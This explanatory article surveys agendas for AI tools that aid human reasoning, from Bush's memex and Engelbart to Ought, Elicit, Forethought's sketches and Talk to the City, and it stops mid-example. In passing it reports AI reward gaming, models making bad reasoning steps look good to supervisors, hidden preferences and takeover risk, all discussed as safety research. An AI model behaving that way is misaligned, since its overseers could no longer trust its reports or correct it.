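# Published agendas and design sketches for AI tools that strengthen human reasoning

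## What these agendas propose and how to read them

AI tools for human reasoning are programs that help people find out what is true, decide well and reach agreements. Since about 2017, researchers and nonprofits, many of them worried about the dangers of advanced AI, have published agendas, which are documents that set out which of these tools ought to exist and why. Some agendas are little more than lists, with a line or a paragraph for each idea. Others consist of design sketches, each describing a tool that does not yet exist in full, including what the user would see, how the software would work, whether anyone could build it with current AI models, and where a builder might start.

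### A browser layer for misleading claims

Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for very fast AI progress, opens its *Design Sketches* (2025) with a proposal called "community notes for everything." It is modeled on a feature of the social network X, where users write short notes under misleading posts. X displays a note only if a large share of readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought wants the same thing on every web page. A reader who meets a doubtful claim in a news article would see a small card beside it with the missing context and links to evidence.

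An AI model would write the card, and a second program, a classifier, would predict whether a broad range of readers would find it helpful. The card could then go up before any ratings came in, and the real ratings would later serve as a check on the classifier. Forethought guesses that a tweet-length post would take about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), which cost roughly one to ten cents at late 2025 prices. Spread over 10,000 readers, that is at most a thousandth of a cent each. The obstacle is adoption rather than money, because the tool does most good when nearly everyone has it, and most people will never go looking for it. Forethought suggests getting platforms and browsers to build it in, or serving experts whom other people already rely on.

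This work is connected to AI risk through a theory of change, meaning the chain of steps by which a project is supposed to lead to its intended effect. Readers see context, so people who make misleading claims start to lose credibility. Public figures and companies then mislead less, because they no longer benefit from it. A society with more honest public information notices dangerous behaviour sooner, including dangerous behaviour by AI developers. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from the change in incentives, and comparatively little from helping individual readers.

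The last step of that chain needs a separate argument, which Lukas Finnveden gives in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Forethought's profile page lists Finnveden as a research affiliate and as a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Finnveden reasons that because hardly any powerful people want AI systems to seize control or humanity to die out, either outcome would mostly result from "unforced errors" by people who underestimated the risk. Finnveden's estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if people held reasonable beliefs about it.

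That figure is one person's judgement and isn't based on a model. The argument also has a weakness, since a company can fully understand the danger and still race ahead because it expects its rivals to. Better information alone doesn't solve that. Forethought makes a similar point about competitive pressure in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, and its proposals include tools for bargaining and for verifying that the other side keeps a deal, as well as tools for checking facts.

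Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that useful AI tools are worth speeding up, even though they expect markets to supply most of the valuable ones eventually. They accept that an outside push may make the most lucrative tools arrive only weeks or months earlier than they otherwise would (the tools' counterfactual speed-up). But when AI improves quickly, they say, a few months can decide whether a protective capability arrives before or after the danger it protects against.

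### The vocabulary

Epistemics means how, and how well, people and institutions form beliefs and decide what to trust. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* defines "AI for epistemics" broadly, to include both AI systems that give more truthful answers and tools that improve their users' beliefs. The definition covers work to stop a chatbot from flattering people as well as the browser layer.

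Two terms describe the fear and the hope behind these agendas. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Existential security is a state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low, so a civilisation that gets lucky for a decade has not reached it.

Differential development is the strategy of speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden applies it to AI itself by proposing to speed up the abilities that give people correct answers to important questions, relative to those that produce risky inventions or accelerate AI research. One objection is that a model that reasons better about policy probably reasons better about everything. Finnveden partly answers this by favouring work that draws out a model's existing abilities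 over work that adds new ones. A hostile model could use its hidden abilities even if its developers hadn't learned to, so learning to use them helps humans more than it helps the model.

Much of this drawing-out happens through scaffolding, software around an AI model that splits a task, calls the model repeatedly and combines the results. A program that flags manipulative passages in an article might separate the text into claims, fetch the works it cites, and query the model several times about each sentence. Scaffolding can get much more out of a model, but the repeated calls multiply the cost. Forethought calculates that an hour's reading would use 3 million tokens with five 1,000-token calls per sentence.

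Ground truth is an independent way to tell whether an answer was right. Code can be run, and a forecast about next month's election can be compared with the result. Philosophical arguments have no such test, and a reader may find one satisfying even if it is bad. Without ground truth, builders can't easily train a tool to be excellent or find out that it has gone wrong. Finnveden hopes to identify ways of reasoning that work on checkable questions and then apply them to uncheckable ones. This plan is sensible, but nobody can directly check whether those ways of reasoning still work on the uncheckable questions.

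Dual use, the potential for a tool to serve harmful ends as well as good ones, is most pressing for the coordination tools. Software that helps nations agree on a treaty could also help companies fix prices or plotters organise a coup, and Forethought names both dangers.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Several proposals depend on tracking how accurate forecasters have been, whether they are pundits or AI models. The usual standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

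The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a number on forecasting performance. For each prediction, take the stated probability and subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not. Square the result, then average over all the predictions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose that four forecasters each predict the same five events, and four of the five events happen:

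| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Sum of squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% for every event | 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 100% for every event | 4 × 0 + 1 = 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Caro | 50% for every event | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Dev | 90% for the four that happened, 20% for the other | 4 × 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.016 |

Ben called four out of five correctly but still loses to Ana because he was certain about the one that failed. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster can't control the first term. The second is a penalty that is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A scoring rule is called "proper" when, as here, an honest forecast gets the best expected score. With *q* at 0.8, the formula gives the exact scores of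 Ana, Ben and Caro.

Dev's score shows that the Brier score rewards more than calibration. Ana's probabilities match the overall frequency perfectly, but she had no idea which event would fail, and Dev did.

Five predictions are far too few to judge a real person. Forethought envisions a usable track record as containing hundreds to tens of thousands of statements. It also proposes using proper scoring rules to test AI models, which will state a probability when asked. Pundits mostly won't give probabilities, and their claims tend to be vague. Forethought's best guess is to take a weighted average over the plausible readings of each claim, so a pundit's score would depend partly on judgements about what the pundit meant.

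### The documents in order

- From 2017: Ought, a nonprofit lab, studied how to split hard questions into small pieces that people or language models could answer. It later built the research assistant Elicit.
- 2023: The AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit that builds tools for public deliberation, published a white paper. So did the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded to give the public more say over new technology.
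- 3 January 2024: Finnveden published *Project ideas*, part of a set of lists on making transformative AI go well by means other than alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- 23 August 2024: Finnveden followed it with *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, which is more selective about what deserves effort.
- 14 March 2025: Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, researchers at Forethought, published *AI Tools for Existential Security*.
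- 25 December 2025 to 6 April 2026: Forethought released its design sketches in instalments. The sketches for checking claims came first. Those for personal decisions followed on 29 January in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), and an overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), on 5 February. The series also covers forecasting and other aids to strategy, and it reached coordination in April.
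- 27 March 2026: Forethought posted *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a ranked list of things that somebody should set up.

The dates for the March and April 2026 pieces are when they were posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, as listed on the forum's index page, *Forethought*.

An agenda is easiest to understand alongside the AI models available when it was written. Ought began when language models could barely write a coherent paragraph. By spring 2026, Forethought believed that many useful tools could already run on existing models, and that the bottleneck had become a shortage of people developing them. As AI took over more of that work, it expected the next bottlenecks to be computing power, ground truth, and whether people trust and adopt the tools.

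The agendas also differ in how tentative their proposals are. Forethought labels its January 2026 sketches a rough research note and says in the overview that the best versions of these tools may look quite different. The ranked list places tools for collective epistemics fifth out of eight and coordination tools sixth, with a note that some colleagues would order the items differently.

### Telling influence from coincidence

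The overview of the design sketches gives two aims: to help people imagine the technology and to encourage builders. Whether builders responded is a factual question, but a difficult one. Direct uptake means that a tool's builders or funders say they drew on a published agenda. Parallel development means that a tool matches a published proposal, but no evidence shows that the proposal influenced it.

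*The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, by the software engineer Griffith, describes a system that resembles one of Forethought's sketches but was developed independently. A couple of days after reading the sketch, which proposes a recommender system that serves users' lasting interests, Griffith remembered having built one about twelve years earlier at a job-listings site. It suggested jobs that people with similar viewing histories had looked at, and it worked well enough to draw visitors away from the site's paid search page.

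Dates are conclusive in that case, but usually less so. Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reviewed systems that show crowdsourced context next to posts and found that social media platforms were increasingly developing features modelled on X's Community Notes. Their review dates from September 2025, three months before Forethought's sketch appeared, so if a platform launches such a feature in 2026, X is a more likely inspiration than the sketch. Sometimes the sketches draw on existing systems. Forethought's sketch of AI-run group facilitation cites the Habermas Machine of 2024 and a service called Chord as evidence that the idea is feasible.

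The field is also small, and its members talk to each other. Forethought's December 2025 acknowledgements include Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Ought; Deger Turan, who led the AI Objectives Institute before moving to the forecasting platform Metaculus; and Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. These people build tools themselves, so ideas could have passed in either direction between their work and the draft sketches months before anything was public.

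Builders' statements about which agendas influenced them are useful but biased evidence. A team seeking a grant has a strong incentive to mention an agenda the funder favours, and a company selling a product has no such incentive. Counting these statements will therefore miss some real influence and include some acknowledgements made out of politeness. Even a sincere acknowledgement doesn't show how much the agenda sped up the work, since the same team might have built much the same thing six months later without it.

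Parallel development suggests that an idea was sound, but also that it would have been developed without an agenda. One of Finnveden's guidelines is to avoid building what others will build better.

A tool's stage of development matters as much as where the idea came from. A prototype is a working version that people can try. A tool is in regular use when people outside the team that built it return to it for their own purposes. The gap between these stages is wide, and as AI makes software easier to write, a prototype becomes weaker evidence that regular use will follow. Forethought noted in December 2025 that early prototypes already existed of its reliability tracker, which would rate public figures on their past statements. It considered getting people to care, earning their trust, and avoiding lawsuits to be bigger challenges.

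## Tools to augment human thinking, from Engelbart to Ought

The idea of building machines to help people think is older than the worry about advanced AI. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed American science during the Second World War, complained in *As We May Think* (1945) that scientists were publishing findings much faster than anyone could find and use them. His example was Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which the world lost for a generation because it never reached the few people who could have built on it.

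Bush thought information was hard to find largely because of the way libraries file it. An index puts each item in one place, under a class and a subclass, and a reader who has found one item must go back to the top to look for the next. Human memory instead jumps from one thought to a related one. Bush therefore proposed the memex, a desk with screens, a keyboard and a store of microfilm so large that someone who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill it. The user could bring up two documents side by side and press a key to join them permanently. Bush called a chain of joined documents a "trail."

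In Bush's example, a man wants to know why the short Turkish bow outperformed the English longbow in the Crusades. He links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity, and adds a page of his own analysis. When the subject comes up in conversation years later, he copies the whole trail for a friend, who adds it to his own memex.

Nobody built the memex as Bush described it. Web links do part of what it was meant to do, but a trail also records one person's route through the evidence, in order, so that someone else can retrace it. A trail can still lead to a false conclusion. Bush left it to the user to guard against this, because he thought machines could take over repetitive thought but could not replace mature thought.

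In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours to find out how much of his thinking was repetitive. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise the same way. He spent hours converting the data, then saw the answer in seconds. He also admitted that he often chose problems because the clerical work looked manageable. Licklider knew that a record of only his own work was weak evidence.

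He proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations that no programmer foresaw. Computers would retrieve, calculate, plot and simulate. People and computers would work in quick exchanges, whereas a scientist at the time might wait a week for a printout.

Licklider expected this partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things eventually, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that they would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Many later AI safety writers also defend augmentation as useful for an interim period.

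### Engelbart's system and the bootstrap

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, worked out the fullest early plan in a report for the Air Force. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, wanted to increase people's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He doubted that native intelligence was what held most people back. He looked for improvements in the whole system of a person and that person's aids, which he labelled H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained:

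- **Human:** the person's senses, movements and mental abilities, including the unconscious ones.
- **Language:** the concepts into which the person divides the world, and the symbols attached to them.
- **Artifacts:** physical objects for handling things or symbols, from pencils to computers.
- **Methodology:** the procedures and strategies with which the person organises work toward a goal.
- **Training:** the practice that makes the person good enough with the other aids for them to be of use.

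Engelbart illustrates this with an office memo. The word "memorandum" belongs to language, because it names a type of document and indicates how to treat it. Pencil, paper and typewriter are artifacts. Methodology covers planning the memo, developing its content, composing it, copying it and sending it out, in a suitable order. Engelbart counts deciding when to stop planning and start writing as a separate skill, the "executive capability," which comes partly from habit and training.

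Each of these activities consists of smaller ones, many of which are shared, so changing one small activity can change many larger ones. Engelbart imagines a typewriter that can quickly copy passages from old drafts. Its owner can put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. This makes it practical to keep more elaborate files, which make it practical to attempt more complicated arguments. Someone who used the machine but kept writing in the old way would gain little.

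A theory like this is hard to test because if the tool, the concepts, the working methods and the training all change together, nobody can tell which change helped. Engelbart accepted that no existing theory could predict how a redesigned system would perform, and he called for experiments. His initial standard of proof was relaxed, though. He expected any real gain to be obvious without sophisticated measurement, and recommended a more scientific approach only if no gain was obvious after a year or so. This standard leaves room for bias, since people who build their own tools may not judge them impartially.

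Engelbart planned to start by bootstrapping. A group of four to six people would build tools to help with their own programming, then use those tools to build better ones. He chose programmers partly because it is easy to check whether a program works, and partly because research on augmentation itself requires a lot of programming. Once the approach had been shown to work, one team would keep making tools for the researchers and another would turn the results into systems for outsiders.

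Engelbart later extended the plan to whole organisations. In *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ*, an organisation's A activity is its main work, such as writing legislation or building mousetraps. B is the effort to get better at A, and C is the effort to get better at B. Engelbart (1999) said in *Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ and Aerospace Industry* that the aim was to "improve the way we improve."

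In 1968 Engelbart's laboratory publicly demonstrated the mouse, clickable links and shared editing at a distance, but it did not race ahead of everyone else. Forty years later, the economist Robin Hanson took this as evidence that a team whose tools improve its tools need not outrun the rest of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, disagreed. He thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test, because a mouse speeds up some of a researcher's work but doesn't change the researcher's brain, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves the system doing the designing.

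Engelbart anticipated a different obstacle in 1962. He wrote that once the tools were good, the hardest problem might be getting people to accept them and apply them to society's most critical problems. Forethought reached much the same view about its browser layer in 2025.

### Could augmented people keep pace with AI?

If the danger is a machine much smarter than any person, one apparent solution is to make people smarter first. Writers on AI risk who discuss this usually mean changing the brain itself, through surgery, genetics or brain scanning. Engelbart had explicitly excluded such changes.

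Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, is sceptical of human augmentation. He considers an extreme plan to scan a person into a computer, neuron by neuron, and then upgrade the copy. He argues that a faithful simulation has to reproduce every biological accident that affects thought, so it needs much more computing power than the brain. An AI designed from scratch doesn't need that fidelity, so he thinks it is likely to come first. He compares the choice to aircraft design, where it was easier to build a 747 than to enlarge a bird or attach jet engines to one. He is not very confident of this, and writes that he might change jobs if someone found an easier and safer route through augmentation.

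The argument is much stronger against brain scans than against tools, because a tool such as a better notebook can be built without simulating a brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a general audience, examines five routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, concludes that having several routes makes superhuman intelligence more likely to arrive, and that most of them probably end in machine superintelligence anyway.

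Brain implants attract particular scepticism. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humans can't be enhanced to keep pace with AI in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. A screen already delivers information to the brain about as fast as a person can absorb it. To do better, an implant would have to connect with the user's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores those. Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. A mechanical horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would build the racing car first.

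Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, if a machine speeds up a share *p* of some work by a factor of *k* and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*). If Licklider's 85% is right and a computer does that part ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 4.3 times as fast. Even if the computer does that part instantly, the remaining 15% limits the gain to a factor of about 6.7. That would be a huge gain for a scientist, but an AI that also did the last 15% would not have this limit.

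*We have to Upgrade* concludes that things cannot go well for humans unless they become superintelligent too, and describes a race to upgrade people before they lose control. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, Carl Shulman (2023), who studies the long-term effects of AI, estimated that the available enhancements would let people keep up for a few weeks or months at most. He expected AI research to keep improving the AI while brains stayed much the same, so that humans would soon contribute almost nothing to any partnership. He still saw some value in enhancement if it helped people make better early decisions, especially in aligning the first very capable systems.

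Yudkowsky and Soares also favour augmenting people, in the hope that smarter humans could find a way out of the danger. People in this debate disagree less than the slogans suggest, since hardly any of them expect humans to outperform improving machines in the long run. The main question is whether a modest gain in human judgement can come soon enough to affect a few very important decisions. Ordinary software has an advantage over brain surgery here because it is available now.

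*Cyborgism* (2023), a post by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher Janus, turned this into a research plan. It concerns base models, language models trained only to predict the next piece of text, which Dupuis and Janus regarded as having no goals. Their output wanders off topic, but they contain a great deal of knowledge, can take on any role and can be restarted as often as the user likes. AI companies normally train these traits out of a model to make it a reliable assistant. Dupuis and Janus feared that this training also brings the model closer to being an autonomous agent with hidden preferences, so they wanted to use base models without it and have a person direct them.

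Their main example of a suitable tool is Loom, an interface that displays a model's text as a branching tree. The user generates several continuations from any point, discards most and carries on from the best. With enough practice, the user learns to predict how the model will respond to small changes in wording. As in Engelbart's plan, the researcher needs training as well as software.

The plan depends on the human being the only one who steers, which may not hold, because someone who picks one of five continuations can choose only from what the model produced. Dupuis and Janus worried more about side effects. They point out that usefulness and independence tend to rise together. A missile becomes far more accurate once it can correct its own course, for example, but it has then taken over some of the aiming. They also thought that tools for safety researchers would probably help other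 AI researchers just as much, and called this the weakest link in their case. The evidence that the method works was mostly anecdotal. AI companies have since put much of their effort into the autonomous agents that the post warned about.

### Factored cognition

Ought had a different way of keeping people in charge of a system that might know more than they do. It started from factored cognition, the idea of splitting a hard question into pieces small enough for someone who sees only one piece to handle. The idea grew out of alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposals for training powerful AI under human supervision.

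Suppose a city official asks whether an electric bus would save money over a diesel one during 12 years of service. With invented figures, the work might go like this:

1. Worker A receives the question, calculates nothing, and asks three smaller questions. How much more does the electric bus cost to buy? How much does it save on energy each year? How much does it save on maintenance each year?
2. Worker B receives only the energy question and splits it again, into the yearly cost of diesel and the yearly cost of electricity for a bus that travels 40,000 miles.
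3. Worker C answers the diesel question: 10,000 gallons at $4 each, or $40,000. Worker D answers the electricity question: 80,000 kilowatt-hours at 15 cents each, or $12,000.
4. Worker B subtracts and reports a saving of $28,000 a year.
5. Two other workers report that the electric bus costs $300,000 more and saves $10,000 a year on maintenance.
6. Worker A multiplies the combined yearly saving of $38,000 by 12 to get $456,000, subtracts the extra $300,000, and tells the official that the bus would save $156,000.

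Now suppose the bus will need a new $200,000 battery in its eighth year. It would then lose $44,000. Every worker answered correctly, but nobody asked about the battery, and only Worker A could have noticed the gap. Factored cognition can fail this way even when all the small steps are easy, because splitting a question well may require the understanding that the method is supposed to do without.

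This approach is attractive for AI safety because language models could eventually replace the workers. A person who could never judge the final answer directly might still be able to check each small step, and so trust the answer. When Ought began, models were too weak to do this work, so it used human volunteers instead.

In one set of experiments, called relay programming, a programmer spent ten minutes on a mathematical coding puzzle, then passed the code and some notes to a stranger, who worked on it for the next ten minutes. Relays solved many of the puzzles. That was encouraging, but each new programmer could read everything written so far, which is far more context than Worker C gets.

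Ought imposed a stricter limit in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid. The method exposed some false claims, because arguments for false claims often contained a step that looked implausible even in isolation. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with a few steps.

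If judges are right about each step of an argument 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they get all the steps of a ten-step argument right only about 35% of the time. Ought thought that clearer guidelines, larger trees of arguments and more kinds of evidence would improve the results, but it never showed that people working this way could answer hard questions reliably.

Language models soon became good enough to do the small tasks themselves, and Ought's paper *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes a way to use them. A developer runs a program that splits a question about a scientific paper into steps, checks the record to find the step that went wrong, and breaks that step down further. Accuracy in describing the placebo used in a medical trial rose from 25% with a simpler program to 65%. It rose from 53% to 70% on whether patients had stuck to their treatment, and from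 38% to 69% on questions about language-technology papers. The improved programs still got about a third of the answers wrong. The person's job had changed from answering one small piece of a question to inspecting and repairing the whole procedure.

### Supervise process, not outcomes

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (April 2022) gave the general argument behind this work. In a process-based system, people understand and supervise the steps the system follows, while an outcome-based system learns whatever produces good final results, and people supervise only those results. Most real systems fall between the two.

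Ought (2022) gives the example of an AI that advises a business on hiring and product launches. Training it on outcomes would teach it to make whatever decisions led to high returns, while training it on process would teach it to make decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly, considered good before seeing the results. An intermediate version would imitate human decisions but use an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among options that looked equally good to the supervisor.

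Ought's short-term case for process-based training is that many important tasks have no readily available outcome to train on. Thirty years is too long to wait to learn whether a long-range forecast was right before correcting the model that made it, and policy decisions and theoretical research raise similar problems. Process-based training would bring AI's benefits to these tasks sooner, an instance of differential development. The long-term case is that a powerful system that learns to maximise a measured result may find a way to raise the measurement while causing a catastrophe. A system that takes only steps its supervisors understand and approve has less opportunity to do so.

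Under process supervision, a supervisor who approves steps that look good may train the AI to make bad steps look good. The AI then games the supervisor's judgment instead of the result, and this is hard to detect where ground truth is missing. Process-based systems may also perform worse, which would make companies reluctant to use them.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared a model trained to judge each step of a mathematical solution with one trained to judge only the final answer. The first model was much more reliable at picking out correct solutions, though OpenAI did not know whether this would hold in other subjects.

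The industry then mostly turned to rewarding outcomes instead of supervising the reasoning process. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model R1 largely by rewarding correct final answers. It listed step-by-step reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, because steps were hard to define, their correctness was hard to judge, and the model could easily exploit the reward model. This weakens the hope that process supervision would perform better in mathematics and code. It weakens Ought's short-term case much less, since that case was about tasks with no correct answers to reward.

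The safety argument has remained in use since Ought's own work on it ended. A January 2025 update to the post *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that the idea is now also called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Under MONA, an overseer rewards each of the AI's actions based on where the overseer judges it is likely to lead, never on what actually happens later. The AI therefore has no incentive to begin a long scheme whose payoff the overseer can't foresee.

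### How Ought became Elicit

By April 2022, Ought described its mission as being to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning," which it pursued through Elicit, an AI research assistant. It had spent the previous year adapting Elicit to reviews of empirical research. A user typed in a question, and Elicit found relevant papers and arranged them in a table, with columns such as the number of participants or the main result. To fill in a column, the software answered the same small question about each paper. This was factored cognition in a form that scientists would pay for, and it had a practical advantage over the film-review experiment because a user who doubted an entry could check the paper.

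Elicit became a separate company in September 2023, with $9 million from investors and Stuhlmüller as chief executive. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against returns to shareholders. In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million and introduced reports that summarise the research on a question. It also offers a workflow for systematic reviews, the exhaustive surveys of evidence that guide much of medicine. The software helps users find studies, screen them against their own criteria and extract data, and it quotes the papers to support what it extracts.

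Independent evidence from the same year suggests that Elicit worked better as a supplement to such searches than as a replacement. The information specialists Oscar Lau and Su Golder compared Elicit with the original searches for four evidence reviews. On average, Elicit found about 40% of the studies included in the reviews, while the original searches had found about 95%. However, a much higher proportion of Elicit's results were relevant, and it found some eligible studies that the original searches had missed. Such software changes quickly, so these figures describe only the 2025 product.

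Part of the original rationale has survived. Elicit says it wants to scale up good reasoning, which is close to Ought's wording of 2022, and the supporting quotations let users inspect how it reached an answer. The argument about catastrophe is much harder to find in what the company tells its customers. On its product pages it mostly advertises accuracy, transparency and time saved, as one would expect from a company selling to pharmaceutical firms and universities. This doesn't show that the founders changed their minds, but customers can value the quotations without knowing or caring that they were once part of a plan for controlling superhuman AI.

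Competition makes Elicit's contribution to that plan harder to judge. In the same month as the 2025 fundraising, OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes a cited report. OpenAI had trained it end to end with reinforcement learning, which is close to the outcome-based extreme on Ought's spectrum. Users can check the citations in both products. If they see little difference between the two, Elicit will have helped show that people want checkable answers, but not that an AI has to reason in human-approved steps to provide them.

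### From the thinker to society

Later agendas kept much of this. They still give machines the tedious work of searching and comparing, as Licklider proposed, and many call for tools that expose their reasoning. Finnveden hopes to find methods that work on checkable questions and apply them to uncheckable ones. The same gap between checkable and uncheckable questions led Ought to process supervision.

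The design sketches mostly leave out the training that Engelbart insisted on. He expected people to learn new concepts and working habits along with the machine, and Dupuis and Janus wanted to train researchers until they had an intuitive sense of how a language model behaves. A card that appears beside a misleading claim, by contrast, requires no practice. A tool meant to reach millions of people who never asked for it can hardly require training, but this gives up the gains Engelbart expected from people reorganising their work around the tool.

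The larger change is in who the tools are for. The tools Bush and Licklider described, like Ought's Elicit, mainly served one person with a hard question, although Bush's scholar did share his trail with a friend. In a fictional scene in Engelbart's 1962 report, a researcher named Joe says that three people working together with the new system are perhaps ten times as effective as three people without it, and predicts that groups will gain more than individuals. The tenfold figure is invented, but the later agendas largely share Joe's prediction. Some of the same people have also moved toward tools for groups. Dupuis, who had wanted to join a single researcher to a language model, later co-founded Mosaic Labs with Sofia Vanhanen and worked on Nexus, a discussion platform meant to improve how groups reason.

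A scientist who gets a bad answer from Elicit has a strong reason to notice and can stop using it. But when a tool summarises the views of thousands of people, most of them will never see how it reached the summary, and some would have preferred a different one. The tool therefore has to be fair to people who disagree, as well as accurate, and Ought's methods for checking one chain of reasoning offer little help with fairness.

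## The AI Objectives Institute and Talk to the City

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who had helped found the free web encryption service Let's Encrypt, co-founded the AI Objectives Institute in 2021. On his homepage, he described the institute's subject as AI and "transformations of capitalism." He died in September 2022, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. The institute published its white paper, *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*, in February 2023.

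The institute's founders thought markets can go wrong in much the same way as AI systems. Developers train an AI to score well on an objective function, a formula that stands in for what they want. If the formula leaves out something people care about, the system may sacrifice it for a higher score. Eckersley attributed some bad market outcomes to components missing from the objective that markets optimise for.

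Suppose a factory owner can make a part for $10 with smoke that does $5 of damage to the neighbours, or for $12 with no smoke. The owner picks the $10 method, even though its total cost, including the damage, is $15. A $5 tax on the smoke adds the damage to the owner's costs and makes the clean method cheaper. But if inspectors measure smoke only at the chimney, and venting it through a side door costs $1, the owner can pay $11 and keep polluting.

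The side door is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people are rewarded for doing well on it. Eckersley saw such failures of regulation as deeply analogous to failures of AI safety. He thought left and right disagree about economic policy partly because they differ over whether markets or bureaucracies will cause more problems. He wanted the institute to reduce both kinds of failure.

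Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, drew a similar comparison in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He observed that all three handle more information than people can by reducing reality to narrow inputs, such as bits, entries on forms and prices. Information that doesn't fit these inputs can't affect the decision.

One objection is that nobody gave the market an objective, because a market is just many people trading for their own reasons. They often get bad results because they can't coordinate. The factory's neighbours would gain by paying the owner $3 a part to switch methods, if organising them cost nothing. Economists have studied such problems for generations, so the comparison with AI is useful only if it adds something to their work. Engineers can also inspect and retrain a model, but a government can't do the same to its citizens.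 In a post on its strategy, the AI Objectives Institute said only that solutions for technical systems "may generalize" to social ones, or the reverse.

The comparison raises a practical problem, because whoever repairs an objective has to find out what people want. This requires what the institute calls collective agency, which is roughly a group's ability to work out what it wants and act on it, and which improves with better cooperation and deliberation. The strategy post offers no way to measure this ability. It likens humanity to players in an escape room, who must solve puzzles, work together and think clearly in limited time. The institute also planned to model the development of AI as a repeated game, in which using a technology in one round makes civilisation either more or less able to use the next one responsibly.

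Deger Turan, who led the institute after Eckersley, helped extend the argument to institutions in general. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) called governments, firms and NGOs the most powerful systems of the day and proposed using technology for public deliberation to align them with what people want.

### From comments to a published report

Talk to the City is the institute's main attempt to build such technology. Polls reach many people but use narrow questions, while focus groups let people explain themselves but include few of them. Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, attribute this trade-off to the limited amount of text human analysts can read. A language model can process thousands of free-form answers.

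The institute originally meant to give each cluster of opinion its own chatbot, which probably explains the name. The version Turan and McKenzie describe instead publishes a report with quotations. This was a safer design, since a chatbot speaking for a group can make up opinions that nobody in the group holds. The software works as follows:

1. An organiser collects comments and uploads them as a spreadsheet. If they come from interviews or meetings, a speech-recognition program transcribes them first.
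2. A language model reads all the text and draws up a list of topics and subtopics.
3. The model goes through each person's words again, extracts the main claims, and files each claim under a subtopic with the passage it came from.
4. The model merges claims that mean the same thing and keeps all the passages attached.
5. The software puts the topics with the most claims first, draws charts and produces a web page. A reader can open a topic, then a claim, then the original words or video clip.

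Some versions grouped comments statistically. *Talk to the City*, a set of notes on the tool by nihia and nishio, describes one such method, BERTopic. It converts each comment into a long list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program called UMAP compresses these lists, and another, HDBSCAN, finds dense clusters among them. A language model can then label each cluster. HDBSCAN may leave a comment out of every cluster if it resembles no other, which is a problem if it is the only comment from a small minority.

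Imagine that a town asks residents how to improve its library, and that the model handles six answers like this:

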